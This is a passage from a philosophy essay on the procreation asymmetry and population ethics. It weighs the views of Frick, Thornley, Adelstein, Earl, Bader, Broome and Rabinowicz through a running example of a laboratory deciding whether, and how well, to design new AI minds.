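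The problem doesn't seem to affect Frick's view in this case. The Selection Requirement gives us a reason to create Bobby at 100 rather than Amy at 1, so A is wrong too, and only C is permissible. Horton's theory can't rule out A in this way, because only Amy exists in A, and C would not have been better for her. Changing the numbers doesn't bring the problem back, because if C is good enough for Bobby to count against B, it is also better for him than A is for Amy. The case might be harder if A and C contained different numbers of people, because the Selection Requirement only compares creating one individual with creating another.

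Abelard Podgorski's theory has a different problem, which Thornley calls impairable-life acceptance. Podgorski weighs people's complaints against an option, and lets the good lives of those who exist only in that option answer some of the complaints. One option defeats another if the unanswered complaints against it are weaker. An option is wrong only if some alternative defeats both it and everything it defeats. Thornley's case is:

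| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| D | 100 | Does not exist |
| E | 0 | 2 |
| F | Does not exist | 1 |

If only D and E are available, Amy has a complaint of strength 100 against E. Bobby's life answers it with a strength of 2, so E is wrong. When we add F, E defeats F because Bobby would be slightly worse off in F. But D doesn't defeat F, since nobody exists in both. D therefore no longer defeats everything that E defeats, and E becomes permissible. The option of creating Bobby with a slightly worse life than he has in E thus makes it permissible for Amy to lose everything good in her life.

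Conditional reasons with the simple bridge avoid this result. The reason to prefer D to E is just as strong when F is available, so E remains wrong. More generally, adding an option can't make a wrong option permissible under that bridge.

The two-stage version lacks this advantage, and its results can be nearly as bad. Suppose Modest would raise the patient's welfare from 10 to 50, while Rich would still reduce it to 2. If the only options are None and Modest, the laboratory clearly ought to build Modest. If Rich is available too, the new mind's 50 extra units slightly outweigh the 48 that the patient would lose, so Rich rules out Modest. None then rules out Rich. The laboratory must therefore build nothing and leave the patient at 10, because it could have built Rich.

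A better rule might be to choose the option with the weakest reason against it, where the reason against an option is the laboratory's strongest reason to choose an alternative instead. The reason against None is now 40, against Modest 2, and against Rich 8, so the laboratory should build Modest. In the original patient case the figures are 2, 40 and 8, so it should build nothing. When there are no costs, this rule gives the same verdicts as the simple bridge. It doesn't restore contraction consistency, since adding Rich in the original patient case still makes None permissible, but there the patient misses out on only 2 units of welfare instead of 40.

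## Deciding to create and deciding on a design

So far the laboratory has chosen among None, Modest and Rich in a single decision, in which only Modest is wrong. But in a real project, managers might approve a new mind in January and engineers might choose its design in June.

Suppose the January decision is final. In June only Modest and Rich remain, so the laboratory should build Rich. It can foresee this in January, and since it has no reason for or against building Rich, it may either go ahead or stop. It ends up with Rich or None, as in the single choice. If the January decision isn't final, None is still available in June, and the laboratory faces the original choice then.

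Splitting the decision matters more when the laboratory will choose badly in June, or when different people make the two decisions. It also matters in Frick's theory, where some reasons become unconditional only once it is too late to avoid creating anyone.

### When creation is settled

Frick's Rule 1 gives an agent an unconditional reason only if the agent can no longer change the fact that it creates someone. Frick says this will typically be because the agent has already created that person, and he applies the rule to parents once they have created the child. Before then, they can comply with their wide-scope reason by not having a child.

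A laboratory is normally in the same position until a mind first runs. Approving a budget, signing a contract or announcing a launch date may make cancelling harder, but the laboratory can still cancel. By the time the mind runs, the engineers have chosen its design. So whenever the laboratory can choose between Modest and Rich, it can also choose None, and its reason to prefer Rich stays conditional.

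This seems right. Merely planning to build something shouldn't give a laboratory an unconditional reason to build Rich, just as planning a robbery doesn't give the burglar a reason to get a crowbar. The conditional reason still counts against building Modest, but the laboratory can comply with it either by building Rich or by cancelling the project.

In unusual cases, creation is settled before the mind exists. Suppose the laboratory launches a space probe whose computer will start a mind on arrival. The engineers can transmit either design during the journey, but they can't stop the computer from running one or the other. If they send nothing, it will run Modest. They are like Smith, who ought to turn up for work on Monday while his letter of acceptance is still in the post.

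To apply Rule 1 here, we have to extend it from the Threshold Requirement to the Selection Requirement. Let *b* be "the laboratory builds a mind" and *r* be "the mind it builds is the Rich one", and suppose that R(*b* → *r*) holds as long as Rich is available. Once the probe has left, U(*b*) is true, so Rule 1 gives R(*r*), an unconditional reason to transmit Rich.

### A company that can cancel and a team that cannot

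Sometimes one agent can change a fact that another can't. Suppose a company's board has ordered a new mind and can still cancel the project. The design team chooses between Modest and Rich but can't affect whether the project goes ahead, since others will finish the work if the team's members resign.

The board and the team have the same wide-scope reason, R(*b* → *r*), where *b* now means that the company builds a mind. If the company will in fact go ahead, U(*b*) is true for the team, so Rule 1 gives the team an unconditional reason to make the mind Rich. U(*b*) is false for the board, so the board has only the conditional reason and can also comply by cancelling.

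The team's reason to prepare Rich is not a reason to want the project to go ahead. If the board cancels, *b* was never true, and the team never had the unconditional reason. That makes little practical difference, because the team's choice of design would then affect nobody. The team should prepare Rich even if it is unsure what the board will do.

Their positions are reversed if Bad is the only design that anyone can produce. The board can't give the mind a life worth living but can still cancel the project, so Rule 2 gives it an unconditional reason to cancel. The team can neither improve the mind's life nor stop the project. If reasons require ability, the team has no reason to do either, though it presumably has a reason to warn the board.

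| Designs available | The board, which can cancel | The team, which can't cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Modest and Rich | Conditional reason to build Rich if it builds either | Unconditional reason to choose Rich |
| Only Bad | Unconditional reason to cancel | No reason it can act on, except to warn the board |

Suppose the team could produce a good design but is going to produce Bad, and the board can't make it do better. For the board, the mind's misery is as unavoidable as if a good design were impossible, so Rule 2 again gives it a reason to cancel. But if the board's members did the design work themselves, and would do it just as badly, Rule 2 would not apply, because they could avoid the misery by working harder. It would be strange if a company could remove a reason not to create a miserable mind by having its board do the careless design work itself.

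### Misery that the laboratory could prevent but won't

The same gap appears when a single agent makes every decision. Suppose a design has a flaw that would leave the mind with a lifetime welfare of −20. After launch, the laboratory could repair the flaw at almost no cost and raise that welfare to 40. It won't, because by then its engineers will have lost interest and moved to another project.

Frick's rules give no unconditional reason against building this mind. Rule 2 applies only if the laboratory can't give the mind a life worth living, and the laboratory could give it one by building it and repairing the flaw. So, as Aaron notes, the rules don't cover misery that is merely foreseeable, although the asymmetry is supposed to cover it.

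The Threshold Requirement still prohibits building the mind and then neglecting it, because the laboratory would be making the conditional false. But it gives no reason against building the mind.

One could try applying Rule 2 whenever *q* is foreseeably false. But "the laboratory gives this mind a life worth living" is also foreseeably false if the laboratory expects to build nothing. It would then have a reason not to build Rich merely because it wasn't going to. A better version asks what would happen if the laboratory did build the mind:

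- Relaxed Rule 2: From R(*p* → *q*), and the fact that if I did *p* I would not do *q*, infer R(¬*p*).

This gives a reason against building the flawed mind and none against building Rich. However, Rule 2 is only Rule 1 applied to the contrapositive, so if we relax one, we relax the other:

- Relaxed Rule 1: From R(*p* → *q*), and the fact that if I did not do *q* I would still do *p*, infer R(*q*).

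Under relaxed Rule 1, a burglar who would still be set on the robbery without a crowbar has a reason to get one. The implication for creation is worse. A laboratory that would build a mind even if the mind were going to be miserable has an unconditional reason to give that mind a life worth living. It can do that only by building the mind, so its determination to build gives it a reason to create a happy mind.

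Frick might do better to leave his rules alone and add a separate principle about planning around one's own failures. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter are known for a case about this. Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off, which would be worse than declining. Jackson and Pargetter held that he ought to decline, because of what he would in fact do if he accepted. Their opponents, called possibilists, think he ought to accept, because he is able to accept and then write the review. (Jackson and Pargetter's position is called actualism, but it concerns what agents would do and has nothing to do with moral actualism.)

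On Jackson and Pargetter's view, the laboratory ought not to build the flawed mind, because it would neglect to repair it. A possibilist would say that the laboratory may build the mind, as long as it then repairs it. Many people dislike Jackson and Pargetter's verdict about the professor because it lets him escape a task by being lazy. That worry hardly arises for the laboratory if the asymmetry is true. The professor has a reason to accept and write the review, but the laboratory has no welfare-based reason to build and repair the mind, so it isn't escaping a task if it doesn't build the mind.

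Letting an agent's future behaviour determine its reasons faces a more general objection. Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, describes a woman named Anjali, whose doctor warns her that any child she conceives in the next six months would have a miserable life. She conceives anyway, because she wants to experience discovering that she is pregnant, and ends the pregnancy in the first trimester as she had planned. If her plans affected whether the child "would be miserable", then the firmer her intention to end the pregnancy, the weaker her reason not to conceive would be. Earl, following McMahan, finds it more likely that her reasons don't depend on her own agency in this way. He concludes that we should consider only facts that don't depend on the procreator's later actions and intentions.

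But this principle seems to give odd results for a laboratory. If we ignore everything the laboratory will do after launch, the flawed mind stays at −20, so there is a reason against building it even if the laboratory has a reliable plan to repair it. Now suppose a mind would do well if left alone, but the laboratory is going to torment it. The principle gives no reason against building this mind, because we have to ignore the torment. We should surely be more worried about the second laboratory. So it seems better to take a laboratory's future conduct into account, at least when the laboratory can't control that conduct now. If it can, for instance by scheduling an automatic repair before launch, it has a good reason to do so.

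### Adelstein's sequence argument

Choices made one after another also provide a way to attack the asymmetry itself. Adelstein (2024), in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, relies on three principles:

- Generative Improvement: You should press a button that benefits an existing person and creates a happy one, even if you will then have the option in the next principle.
- Modification Improvement: Once you have pressed it, you should press a second button that cancels the existing person's benefit and gives the new person a benefit many times larger.
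- Sequential Desirability: If you should press some buttons in a certain order, you should also press a single button that has the same effects.

In his example, the first button creates a happy person who will live to 70 and gives a 70-year-old stranger one extra year. The second takes back the stranger's year and lets the new person live to 90. Each seems worth pressing when you come to it. Together they leave the stranger as he was and create someone who lives to 90. So by Sequential Desirability, you should press a third button that only creates that person, and the asymmetry is false.

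Adelstein adds further steps to argue that there is a reason to create anyone whose welfare would be greater than the creator's loss from creating them. The laboratory would then have a reason to build Rich if its own loss were below 90.

A defender of the asymmetry might reject the first principle because creating a happy person is incomparable with creating nobody, and a small benefit to a stranger doesn't change this. Adelstein replies that *some* benefit to the stranger must be large enough to justify creating the person. The argument then works as long as an even larger benefit to the new person would justify taking the stranger's benefit back. A ceiling on welfare could block this. Suppose nobody can have more than 100,000 units of welfare, the stranger must gain 50,000 to justify creating someone at 10,000, and taking that gain back requires a benefit four times as large. The new person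 would then have to receive 200,000 units, which is impossible. But Adelstein points out that this reply needs several controversial assumptions, and it seems much too elaborate to be the real explanation.

A better reply uses backward induction, which means working out what you will do at the last step before deciding on the earlier ones. If you press the first button, you will then press the second, so the stranger will gain nothing. The stranger's extra year is therefore no reason to press the first button.

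Adelstein finds this irrational. He imagines someone about to press a button that will create a baby and also help a stranger. A friend offers to give the baby 20 million times the stranger's benefit if the stranger goes without. The would-be parent agrees that accepting would be right, and for that reason decides not to have the baby. Adelstein accepts Michael Huemer's point that it can be rational to refuse to do something because you predict that you would then act wrongly, but thinks it is clearly irrational to refuse because you would then do something else worthwhile.

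Promises suggest that it needn't be irrational. Suppose a sponsor will give a stranger a small gift if I promise Ann a lift, but keeping the promise will require me to cancel the gift. Ann could get a taxi that would suit her equally well. If I make the promise, I should keep it, but then nobody is better off. So the gift was no reason to make the promise, even though I would have acted well in keeping it.

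Adelstein also objects that backward induction can lead us to choose a worse button. Suppose one button gives an existing person 10 units but makes the second button available, while another gives that person only 8 units and doesn't make the second button available. Someone using backward induction presses the button that gives 8. But this is sensible if you would otherwise take the 10 units back, because the existing person then ends up with 8 units instead of none.

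Adelstein could say that promises are a poor comparison, since Ann gains nothing from the lift and the new person gains 90 happy years. This difference is real, and it was already a problem for Frick's use of promises. But it means that much of the argument's force comes from the idea that a good life is worth creating, not from the sequence alone. On Frick's view, the reason to press the second button becomes unconditional only once the first has settled that the person will exist, so it can't count in favour of a single button that settles both things at once.

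Defenders of the asymmetry must still accept the uncomfortable conclusion that, before pressing anything, they should hope they won't later press the second button, even though they know that pressing it would be right when the time came.

### Thornley's levers

Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues against every view on which we are permitted but not required to create people with good lives. He divides these views by what they imply about a choice between creating Amy at a welfare of 1 and creating Bobby at 100. Narrow views permit either. Wide views require us to create Bobby, and Thornley counts Frick's among them. (His "wide" views need not treat existence as a benefit, as Parfit's Wide Total Principle does.)

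For narrow views, he adds a third option of creating both people at 10. There are then three possibilities, and he finds each of them implausible:

- Creating Amy alone at 1 is still permissible, although the new option would be better for her, would create only good lives and would be perfectly equal.
- Creating both at 10 is permissible, although Bobby could have had 100 and Amy need not have existed.
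- Only creating Bobby at 100 is permissible. Adding an option that is itself wrong has then made it wrong to create Amy alone.

Wide views can avoid this problem, because they already hold that creating Amy alone is wrong. They face a difficulty when we make two choices in succession. We first decide whether to create Amy at 1. Once that decision is final, we decide whether to create Bobby at 100. Each choice seems optional on its own, but if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, we end up with the outcome that was wrong to choose in the single choice.

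Posting as EJT (2024), in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, he illustrates this with two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy. Bobby will come to exist unless we pull the right one. If someone ties the levers together, we can only pull both, which leaves Amy alone, or neither, which leaves Bobby alone. He then argues:

1. On a wide view, it is wrong to pull both levers when they are tied together.
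2. If it makes no moral difference whether they are tied, it is also wrong to pull both separately. So if we have pulled the left lever, we must not pull the right one.
3. If our past choices make no moral difference, we must not pull the right lever even if we never pulled the left one.
4. Pulling the right lever is just declining to create Bobby. So we are required to create Bobby, which wide views deny.

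A wide view must therefore let permissibility depend on whether the levers are tied or on what we did in the past. Thornley thinks neither should matter. If past choices count, a friend who wants advice about having a child must first tell you about any earlier decisions to have or not have one. If the friend once declined to have a child who would have been happier, having this one might now be wrong, however wonderful its life would be.

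The case also applies to the laboratory. In March it decides whether to build Modest, and in April whether to build Rich. If it approves Modest and then rejects Rich, it reaches in two decisions an outcome it could not permissibly choose in one.

In the comments on EJT's post, Michael St. Jules defends a view on which what we may do depends on which options are still open. Before we pull anything, a plan that leaves only Amy is wrong, because we could instead have only Bobby. Once we have pulled the left lever, Amy will exist whatever we do next, so we can no longer have only Bobby, and we may decline to create him. On this view, if we made a mistake, it was that we didn't bind ourselves to create Bobby before creating Amy.

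Thornley asks why we should have bound ourselves. Doing so wouldn't have been better for Amy, and if it would have been better for Bobby, we seem to have a reason to create him even when he is the only person we could create. Frick at least has an answer, because the Selection Requirement isn't meant to benefit either of them. It rests on a comparison between having Amy alone and having Bobby alone, which we can no longer make once Amy exists. We should therefore expect past choices to matter, since they determine which comparisons are left.

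Another commenter, Lukas Gloor, thinks the fault lies in the agent's attitude, because creating only Amy when you could easily have created only Bobby shows that you gave no thought to the interests of possible people. He thinks the fault is smaller when waiting for the happier child would be a serious burden, as for someone who wants a child at 20 and would have to wait 15 years for a new medical technique. Thornley doubts that intentions affect whether an act is permissible, as opposed to how much we should blame the agent.

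St. Jules's reply seems the best one for Frick, but it leaves unclear whether the laboratory's March decision was wrong. Building Modest in March is compatible with building Rich in April, so a possibilist might find nothing wrong with it. In April, when Modest already exists, the laboratory is permitted to reject Rich. If it does, it will have carried out a forbidden plan without doing anything wrong at either step. On Jackson and Pargetter's approach, the laboratory acts wrongly in approving Modest in March if it would go on to reject Rich. So Frick again seems to need a principle about planning around one's own later choices. If nobody in March could have foreseen the Rich design, it's hard to see that the laboratory did anything wrong.

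### Creation as a process

These arguments treat creation as something that happens at a single moment, when someone pulls a lever or presses a button. Earl argues that this is a mistake, and that the usual statements of the asymmetry use "create" too broadly. Anjali conceives a child but stops long before it could suffer, so she doesn't seem to go against our reason not to create miserable people. He therefore replaces the two halves of the asymmetry with these:

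- If someone's life would be miserable, that is a strong moral reason not to *finish* creating them.
- If someone's life would be happy, that is no moral reason to *begin* creating them.

The revised claims allow that we may have a reason to finish creating a happy person whom we have already begun to create. Earl grants that consistency favours accepting such a reason and treating it as strong. It needn't be an obligation, since other reasons or a woman's right to control her own body could defeat it.

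His account suggests another reply to Adelstein. We might acquire a reason to do more for the new person only once we have begun to create them. A single button that creates a happy person would start and finish creating them in one act, so there would be no earlier stage at which we had a reason to continue. Like Frick's view, this reply requires us to reject Sequential Desirability or deny that the first button is worth pressing.

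Makers of AI minds might work in stages too. Suppose a laboratory trains a general network for several months, spends a few weeks shaping it into a particular mind, and then launches it. If the first stage already begins to create someone, cancelling after that stage is no longer neutral. The laboratory would have a reason to finish a happy mind, although on Frick's view it could still cancel freely.

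But it isn't clear whom the laboratory would have begun to create. An embryo will normally become one particular child, while the same half-trained network might become either Modest or Rich, depending on later training. If those are different individuals, the first stage doesn't begin to create either of them in particular. Earl's reason to finish would then arise only once training had determined which mind would result. Before then, the laboratory could switch from Modest to Rich without abandoning anyone.

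Engineers can also save a half-trained network and return to it years later, which parents can't do with a pregnancy. If a saved network already counts as a particular mind in the making, a laboratory could accumulate thousands of them, each with a claim to be completed. This would be surprising for a theory meant to preserve the view that creating happy beings is optional. Earl could avoid it by saying that the process begins only once an individual with moral status exists, but on many views that wouldn't happen until very late in training, or possibly until after launch.

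Earl himself considers a harder case, in which a dying scientist has built a machine that will combine a sperm and an egg and gestate the result until birth. The scientist has only a few seconds left to switch it on, and the child would be miserable. Flipping the switch would start the process, and nobody would be there to stop it, so Earl's revised asymmetry provides no reason against flipping it. Earl replies that the scientist may deserve criticism for other reasons, such as adding needless suffering to the world, and that the case is too improbable to matter much.

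This situation is much more likely with software. A laboratory could easily set up an automated system that trains a mind, tests it and launches it without anyone's approval. If the engineers lose access to the system after starting a run, they can't stop it. Frick's Rule 2 does give them a reason not to start the run if the resulting mind would be Bad, because they couldn't later act on a reason not to *finish* creating that mind.

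## Welfare as good only if its bearer exists

Many population ethicists, especially consequentialists, first ask which outcomes are better and then derive our reasons for action from the answer. They may want to know whether the world would be better with the Rich mind in it, regardless of what the laboratory has reason to do.

In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell finds it plausible that a world full of flourishing lives is better than one without them. He agrees that we have no general duty to procreate, but thinks this doesn't mean that good lives add nothing good. Frick can accept that criticism because he starts from a stronger premise, that we don't have even a weak reason to create a life because it would be good. He adds that if one available option makes the world go better than another, all things considered, we have at least a defeasible reason to choose it. Since the laboratory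 has no such reason to prefer Rich to None, building Rich doesn't make the world better.

This commits him to an evaluative asymmetry on which, other things equal, adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy life doesn't make it better. Michael Tooley tries to avoid this by holding that a new happy life does make the world better, although we have no reason to create it. Frick replies that it is unclear what "better" could mean if it made no difference to what we have reason to do. That seems right, but it also lets Chappell argue that because a happy life makes the world better, we have a reason to create it. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, also thinks we have a reason to create well-off individuals, though he thinks our reason not to create equally badly-off individuals is stronger.

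### Conditional goodness and three claims that resemble it

A defender of the asymmetry can resist Chappell's inference by appealing to conditional goodness. According to Bader's *The asymmetry*, an individual's welfare is good, and gives us reasons, only if that individual exists. If the Rich mind exists, it is better that it has 90 than 40, but it doesn't follow that its coming to exist is good. Conditional goodness is easy to confuse with three other claims.

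If welfare is good only if its bearer exists, a happy life still has positive value for the one who lives it. The Rich mind's life would be very good for it, whereas a life at zero is neutral for the one who lives it. The good in the Rich mind's life can also make up for bad things in it. McMahan discusses Christopher Belshaw's view that good experiences can't offset bad ones unless the individual desires them. That view implies that we should end an infant's life for its own sake. Conditional goodness doesn't imply this, because it restricts only what a good life can do to justify creating someone. On Bader's account, only the life that nobody lives in None lacks value, and lacking value is different from having a value of zero.

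Another is that a happy life and non-existence are equally good. This can't be right for every happy life, because it would make Modest and Rich equally good.

The remaining claim is that existence and non-existence are incomparable. Bader thinks this follows from conditional goodness, but one can accept it without accepting conditional goodness. As Frick reports, Parfit thought that adding a person with a worthwhile life makes an outcome better in one respect but also makes the comparison less precise, so that often neither outcome is better overall. On Parfit's view, the Rich mind's welfare would count in favour of its existence, though perhaps not enough to make the outcome better overall.

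One can also accept something like conditional goodness without complete incomparability. Frick says that None is "on a par" with Modest and with Rich, and he illustrates this relation with artists. Neither Shakespeare nor Bach was the greater artist, but they weren't exactly equal either, since a slightly less great Shakespeare wouldn't automatically rank below Bach. We can still compare writers with composers, because Arthur Conan Doyle was clearly a lesser artist than Bach. Frick wants to say that None is better than Bad, which requires that None be comparable with at least some outcomes that contain an extra mind. Bader accepts that we can't say None is better than Bad.

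### Why one complete scale doesn't work

Frick needs something like parity because the evaluative asymmetry has absurd results if, of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. On that assumption, None is better than Modest, because None is not worse than Rich and Rich is better than Modest. That is odd, since nothing seems to count against building Modest when no better design is available.

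Another design might give a mind a lifetime welfare of 150. By the asymmetry, None is not worse than this outcome either, so it must be better than Rich. If welfare has no upper limit, we can repeat the argument for every design, so None is better than creating any happy mind. Even David Benatar, who argues that it is generally wrong to have children, would reject this conclusion. He thinks the bad things in a life count against creating it, but a life with nothing bad in it would be no worse than no life.

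### Deriving value from reasons

Frick solves this problem by making the value of outcomes depend on our reasons. He builds on T. M. Scanlon's "buck-passing" account of value, according to which calling a thing good is just saying that it has other features that give us reasons to respond to it. Its goodness is not a further reason. For example, we admire a painting for features such as its colours and the subtlety of its faces, and the fact that it is good adds no reason beyond those features.

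Frick applies this only to comparisons between outcomes, and he makes it a biconditional, so that facts about reasons also settle which outcome is better:

- In a given choice, one available outcome is better than another if and only if, and because, a fully informed agent would have all-things-considered reason to bring about the first rather than the second.

An "outcome" here includes the act that produces it. With nobody else affected, the view gives these results for the laboratory:

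| Choice | What the laboratory has reason to do | Which outcome is better |
|---|---|---|
| Bad or None | Choose None | None |
| Modest or None | No reason either way | Neither (on a par) |
| Rich or None | No reason either way | Neither (on a par) |
| Modest or Rich | Choose Rich | Rich |

"On a par" fits the second and third rows better than "equally good", because the laboratory's indifference persists when None, Modest and Rich are all available. Frick would still place None on a par with both designs. He criticises having a moderately happy child instead of a very happy one, but he thinks it would be too strong to say that this makes the world go worse than having no child. So the laboratory can make a mistake by building Modest even if the outcome is no worse than if it had built nothing.

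Jonathan Dancy worried that a biconditional of this kind settles a large dispute in favour of consequentialists, since doing what we have most reason to do would always produce the best outcome. Frick replies that consequentialists explain our reasons by how good the outcome is, whereas he thinks the outcome is best because we have most reason to bring it about.

### Why betterness can depend on the options

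If value depends on reasons, and our reasons to prefer one outcome to another can depend on what else is available, then the relative value of the two outcomes can also depend on what else is available. But Parfit wrote that how good two outcomes are relative to each other can't depend on whether a third outcome that never happens might have happened.

Frick answers with a case from Frances Kamm. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You could throw Peter off a bridge into its path, which would paralyse him but save the five. Many people think this would be wrong, so you have more reason to let the five die. But suppose you could also permissibly redirect the trolley towards Peter, killing him and saving the five. Throwing him off the bridge is now less harmful to him than something you may do anyway, and Kamm argues that this can make throwing him permissible. You then arguably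 have most reason to throw him, although you would have had more reason to let the five die if you couldn't redirect the trolley.

The case makes it plausible that our reasons depend on which options are available. As Frick acknowledges, it shows that value also depends on them only if we already accept the buck-passing view. Someone on Parfit's side can say that, in both versions, five survivors and a paralysed Peter are a better result than five deaths, and that adding the third option only affects whether you may bring about the better result.

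### Bader's account of general good

Bader starts with what is good for individuals instead of deriving value from reasons. He argues that "better for the Rich mind" compares two lives the mind might have, so it applies only if the mind exists in both outcomes. In None there is no life to compare with the one at 90. He adds that general good consists only of what is good for individuals, and that nothing is good impersonally, from the point of view of the universe. On this view, the outcome with the Rich mind can't be better than None from any standpoint.

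Bader can still rank Rich above Modest. He rejects the usual requirement that a better outcome must be better for someone in particular, and holds that we can compare outcomes if they contain the same number of lives.

Some philosophers reject Bader's starting point. Spencer thinks that never existing can serve a miserable person's interests better than existing, and Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, finds nothing strange in wishing, for someone's sake, that they had never been born. Such a wish doesn't require us to assign a welfare level to someone who doesn't exist. If they are right, existing could be better for the Rich mind than not existing, and Bader's argument that the two are incomparable would fail.

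His account also implies that Bad is not worse than None, since those outcomes contain different numbers of lives too. The reason against building Bad therefore has to come from somewhere other than value, and Bader finds it in a requirement of consistency. Suppose the Bad mind's welfare would fall steadily throughout its life until the total reached −20. Stopping the mind halfway would leave it at −10, and stopping it after a quarter of its life would leave it at −5. However early we stop it, it would have been better for the mind if we had stopped it earlier still. An ideal agent who always stopped a life when that would improve it would have stopped this one before any moment at which it could exist. So we can't consistently create the Bad mind and also be committed to doing what is best for it at every moment. (For lives that start well and end terribly, Bader loosens the requirement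 so that the only choice at each moment is to stop the life or let it run to its end.)

No similar conflict arises with Rich. The same agent would let the Rich mind run, but a commitment not to cut a good life short doesn't require anyone to start one. Bader applies the same account of value to happy and miserable lives, and traces the asymmetry between them to the fact that we can shorten a life until nothing is left. This is an advantage over Frick's theory, which critics say explains the asymmetry by assuming another one.

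But the argument works only if there is no shortest possible life. If there were one, the cuts would end at that life rather than at no life at all. Bader suggests that misery takes time but has no minimum duration. That is harder to accept for software, which runs in discrete steps. A digital mind might need a certain number of steps to feel anything, and its shortest possible life might have a welfare of −1. If the program stopped any sooner, there would be no mind, which on Bader's view isn't better. His requirement would then give the laboratory no reason against creating a mind with that short, unpleasant life.

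### Broome's objection

In *Weighing Lives* (2004), Broome rejects the idea that adding a person is often neither good nor bad, which he calls "the intuition of neutrality". Rabinowicz sets out and answers the objection that Broome considers his most serious, which concerns choices that add someone and also affect people who would exist anyway.

In a version for the laboratory, four people already exist. The engineers can start a new mind at a low or a high setting, and the same mind would exist either way. The high setting uses resources that the four people need. D is a further possibility, in which the people lose those resources but the laboratory creates no mind:

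| Outcome | Each of the four people | New mind |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Does not exist |
| B | 50 | 40 |
| C | 45 | 90 |
| D | 45 | Does not exist |

Broome's reasoning then goes:

1. C is better than B. The people lose 20 units between them, and the mind gains 50.
2. B is not worse than A, because it only adds a happy mind.
3. If C were worse than A, then B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A. That contradicts 2.
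4. So C is not worse than A.

An egalitarian might dispute the first step, since C makes the people worse off to help a mind that ends up much better off than they are. But the argument works equally well if C leaves the people at 48 and the mind at 50, which gives a higher total and a more equal distribution than B.

The conclusion is hard to reconcile with neutrality as most of us understand it. In C, the people are worse off than in A, which is bad, and there is an extra happy mind, which is neutral. A bad change combined with a neutral one should be bad overall, but C is not worse than A, so the new mind's existence has cancelled the people's loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it swallows up losses.

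C isn't better than A either. A is better than D, so if C were better than A, C would also be better than D. But C differs from D only in containing an extra happy mind.

Much larger losses can be cancelled out in the same way if an outcome adds enough people. Broome thinks it incredible that causing many additional people to exist might keep an event such as global warming from being bad overall.

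### Rabinowicz on permissible preferences

Rabinowicz accepts that neutrality is greedy and denies that this is a problem. He thinks a change can be "neutral" in two senses. It can leave the world equally good, in which case we can ignore it when adding up good and bad effects, or it can merely make the world neither better nor worse. In his view, adding a happy mind is neutral only in the second sense, so we shouldn't assume that it never affects how we weigh other changes.

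He also explains where the incomparability comes from. Broome had complained that it looks ad hoc. In the usual examples, such as Sartre's student, who must choose between his country and his family, different kinds of value conflict, and nothing like this seems to happen when we simply add a person. For Rabinowicz, one outcome is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and two outcomes are on a par if we may prefer either. People may reasonably differ about how good a life has to be before they prefer that it be added. Let *w* be this threshold. Someone with threshold *w* ranks outcomes by

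*V*(*w*) = Σ (welfare − *w*), summed over everyone who exists in the outcome.

Suppose any threshold from 0 to 100 is permissible. Three of them give these scores:

| Threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 140 | 170 | 100 |
| 50 | 0 | −10 | 20 | −20 |
| 80 | −120 | −160 | −130 | −140 |

C scores higher than B in every row, and A scores higher than D, so C is better than B and A is better than D. But people prefer C to A if their threshold is below 70, and A to C if it is above 70. Since we may have either preference, A and C are on a par.

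Rabinowicz points out that Broome's own theory is no less greedy. Broome holds that there is a single neutral level, but that its location is vague. If that level could be 50 or 80, it is indeterminate whether C is better than A. Broome concedes this, but says that his theory, unlike the view he is criticising, wasn't meant as an account of neutrality.

Rabinowicz shows that neutrality is consistent, but his account has implications that a defender of conditional reasons shouldn't want to accept. Someone with a threshold of 50 prefers Rich to None because the Rich mind would have a welfare of 90. Good lives therefore count in favour of creating their bearers, at least for people with low enough thresholds. On this account, we may also prefer that four existing people lose out for the sake of a mind that need never exist. If welfare is good only if its bearer exists, the four people's loss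 counts against C, and nothing about the new mind should make up for that loss when the alternative is A.

### Giving up the fixed ranking

Frick would say that C is worse than A, as neutrality intuitively suggests. He defends a similar verdict by dividing the change into two parts, as Broome does. He argues that making the existing people worse off is bad and adding new people afterwards doesn't make things better, so the result must be worse than the original. But this doesn't follow if the outcomes may be on a par. Bach was not a greater artist than a slightly less great Shakespeare would have been, but it doesn't follow that Bach was less great than the actual Shakespeare. Frick has a better argument from reasons. The existing people's loss is a reason to choose A rather than C, and there is no reason to choose C rather than A, so A is better on the buck-passing view.

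Frick can combine this verdict with the first two steps of Broome's argument because he rejects the assumption of a fixed ranking. In a choice between just two options, C is better than B, B is not worse than A, and A is better than C. These comparisons would be inconsistent if each had to hold whatever else was available. Frick thinks the pattern is harmless because nobody faces all three choices at once, so nobody receives contradictory instructions.

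When A, B and C are all available, Frick would rank them in two stages, as he does for Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, a related puzzle about larger populations. If the laboratory creates the mind, it has reason to choose C over B. Given that, it has reason to choose A over C. The ranking from best to worst is then A, C, B, so B is worse than A, although it wasn't when C was unavailable. Frick explains the same change in Parfit's case by saying that the added people would have a complaint of injustice, since they could have been better off at a smaller cost to others. The new mind in B could likewise complain that it might have had 90.

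This explanation fails if we replace the two settings with two designs. Suppose B contains the Modest mind and C the Rich mind, with the same welfare levels as before. The laboratory still has reason to prefer C to B, provided the Selection Requirement is strong enough to outweigh the people's loss of 20, and it still has reason to prefer A to C. If "better than" is transitive within a single choice, A must be better than B. But the Modest mind has no complaint about B, because it couldn't have had a better life, and the four people are equally well off in A and B, so it is hard to see what reason the laboratory has to prefer A to B. Frick could appeal to the criticism the laboratory would deserve for not building Rich, but in the case where building Rich would not have made the people worse off, he denied that such criticism made Modest worse than None.

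On Spencer's actualism, the ranking also isn't fixed, since the new mind's interests count in favour of C only if the laboratory creates that mind. This doesn't help Frick, who wants C to be worse than A whatever the laboratory does.

### What value adds to the reasons

The case with two designs suggests that asking which outcomes are better can raise a problem that the reasons alone do not. The laboratory has a reason to choose C over B, a reason to choose A over C, and no reason to choose anything over A, so it should choose A. It needs to know whether B is worse than A only if it wants a complete account of which outcomes are better.

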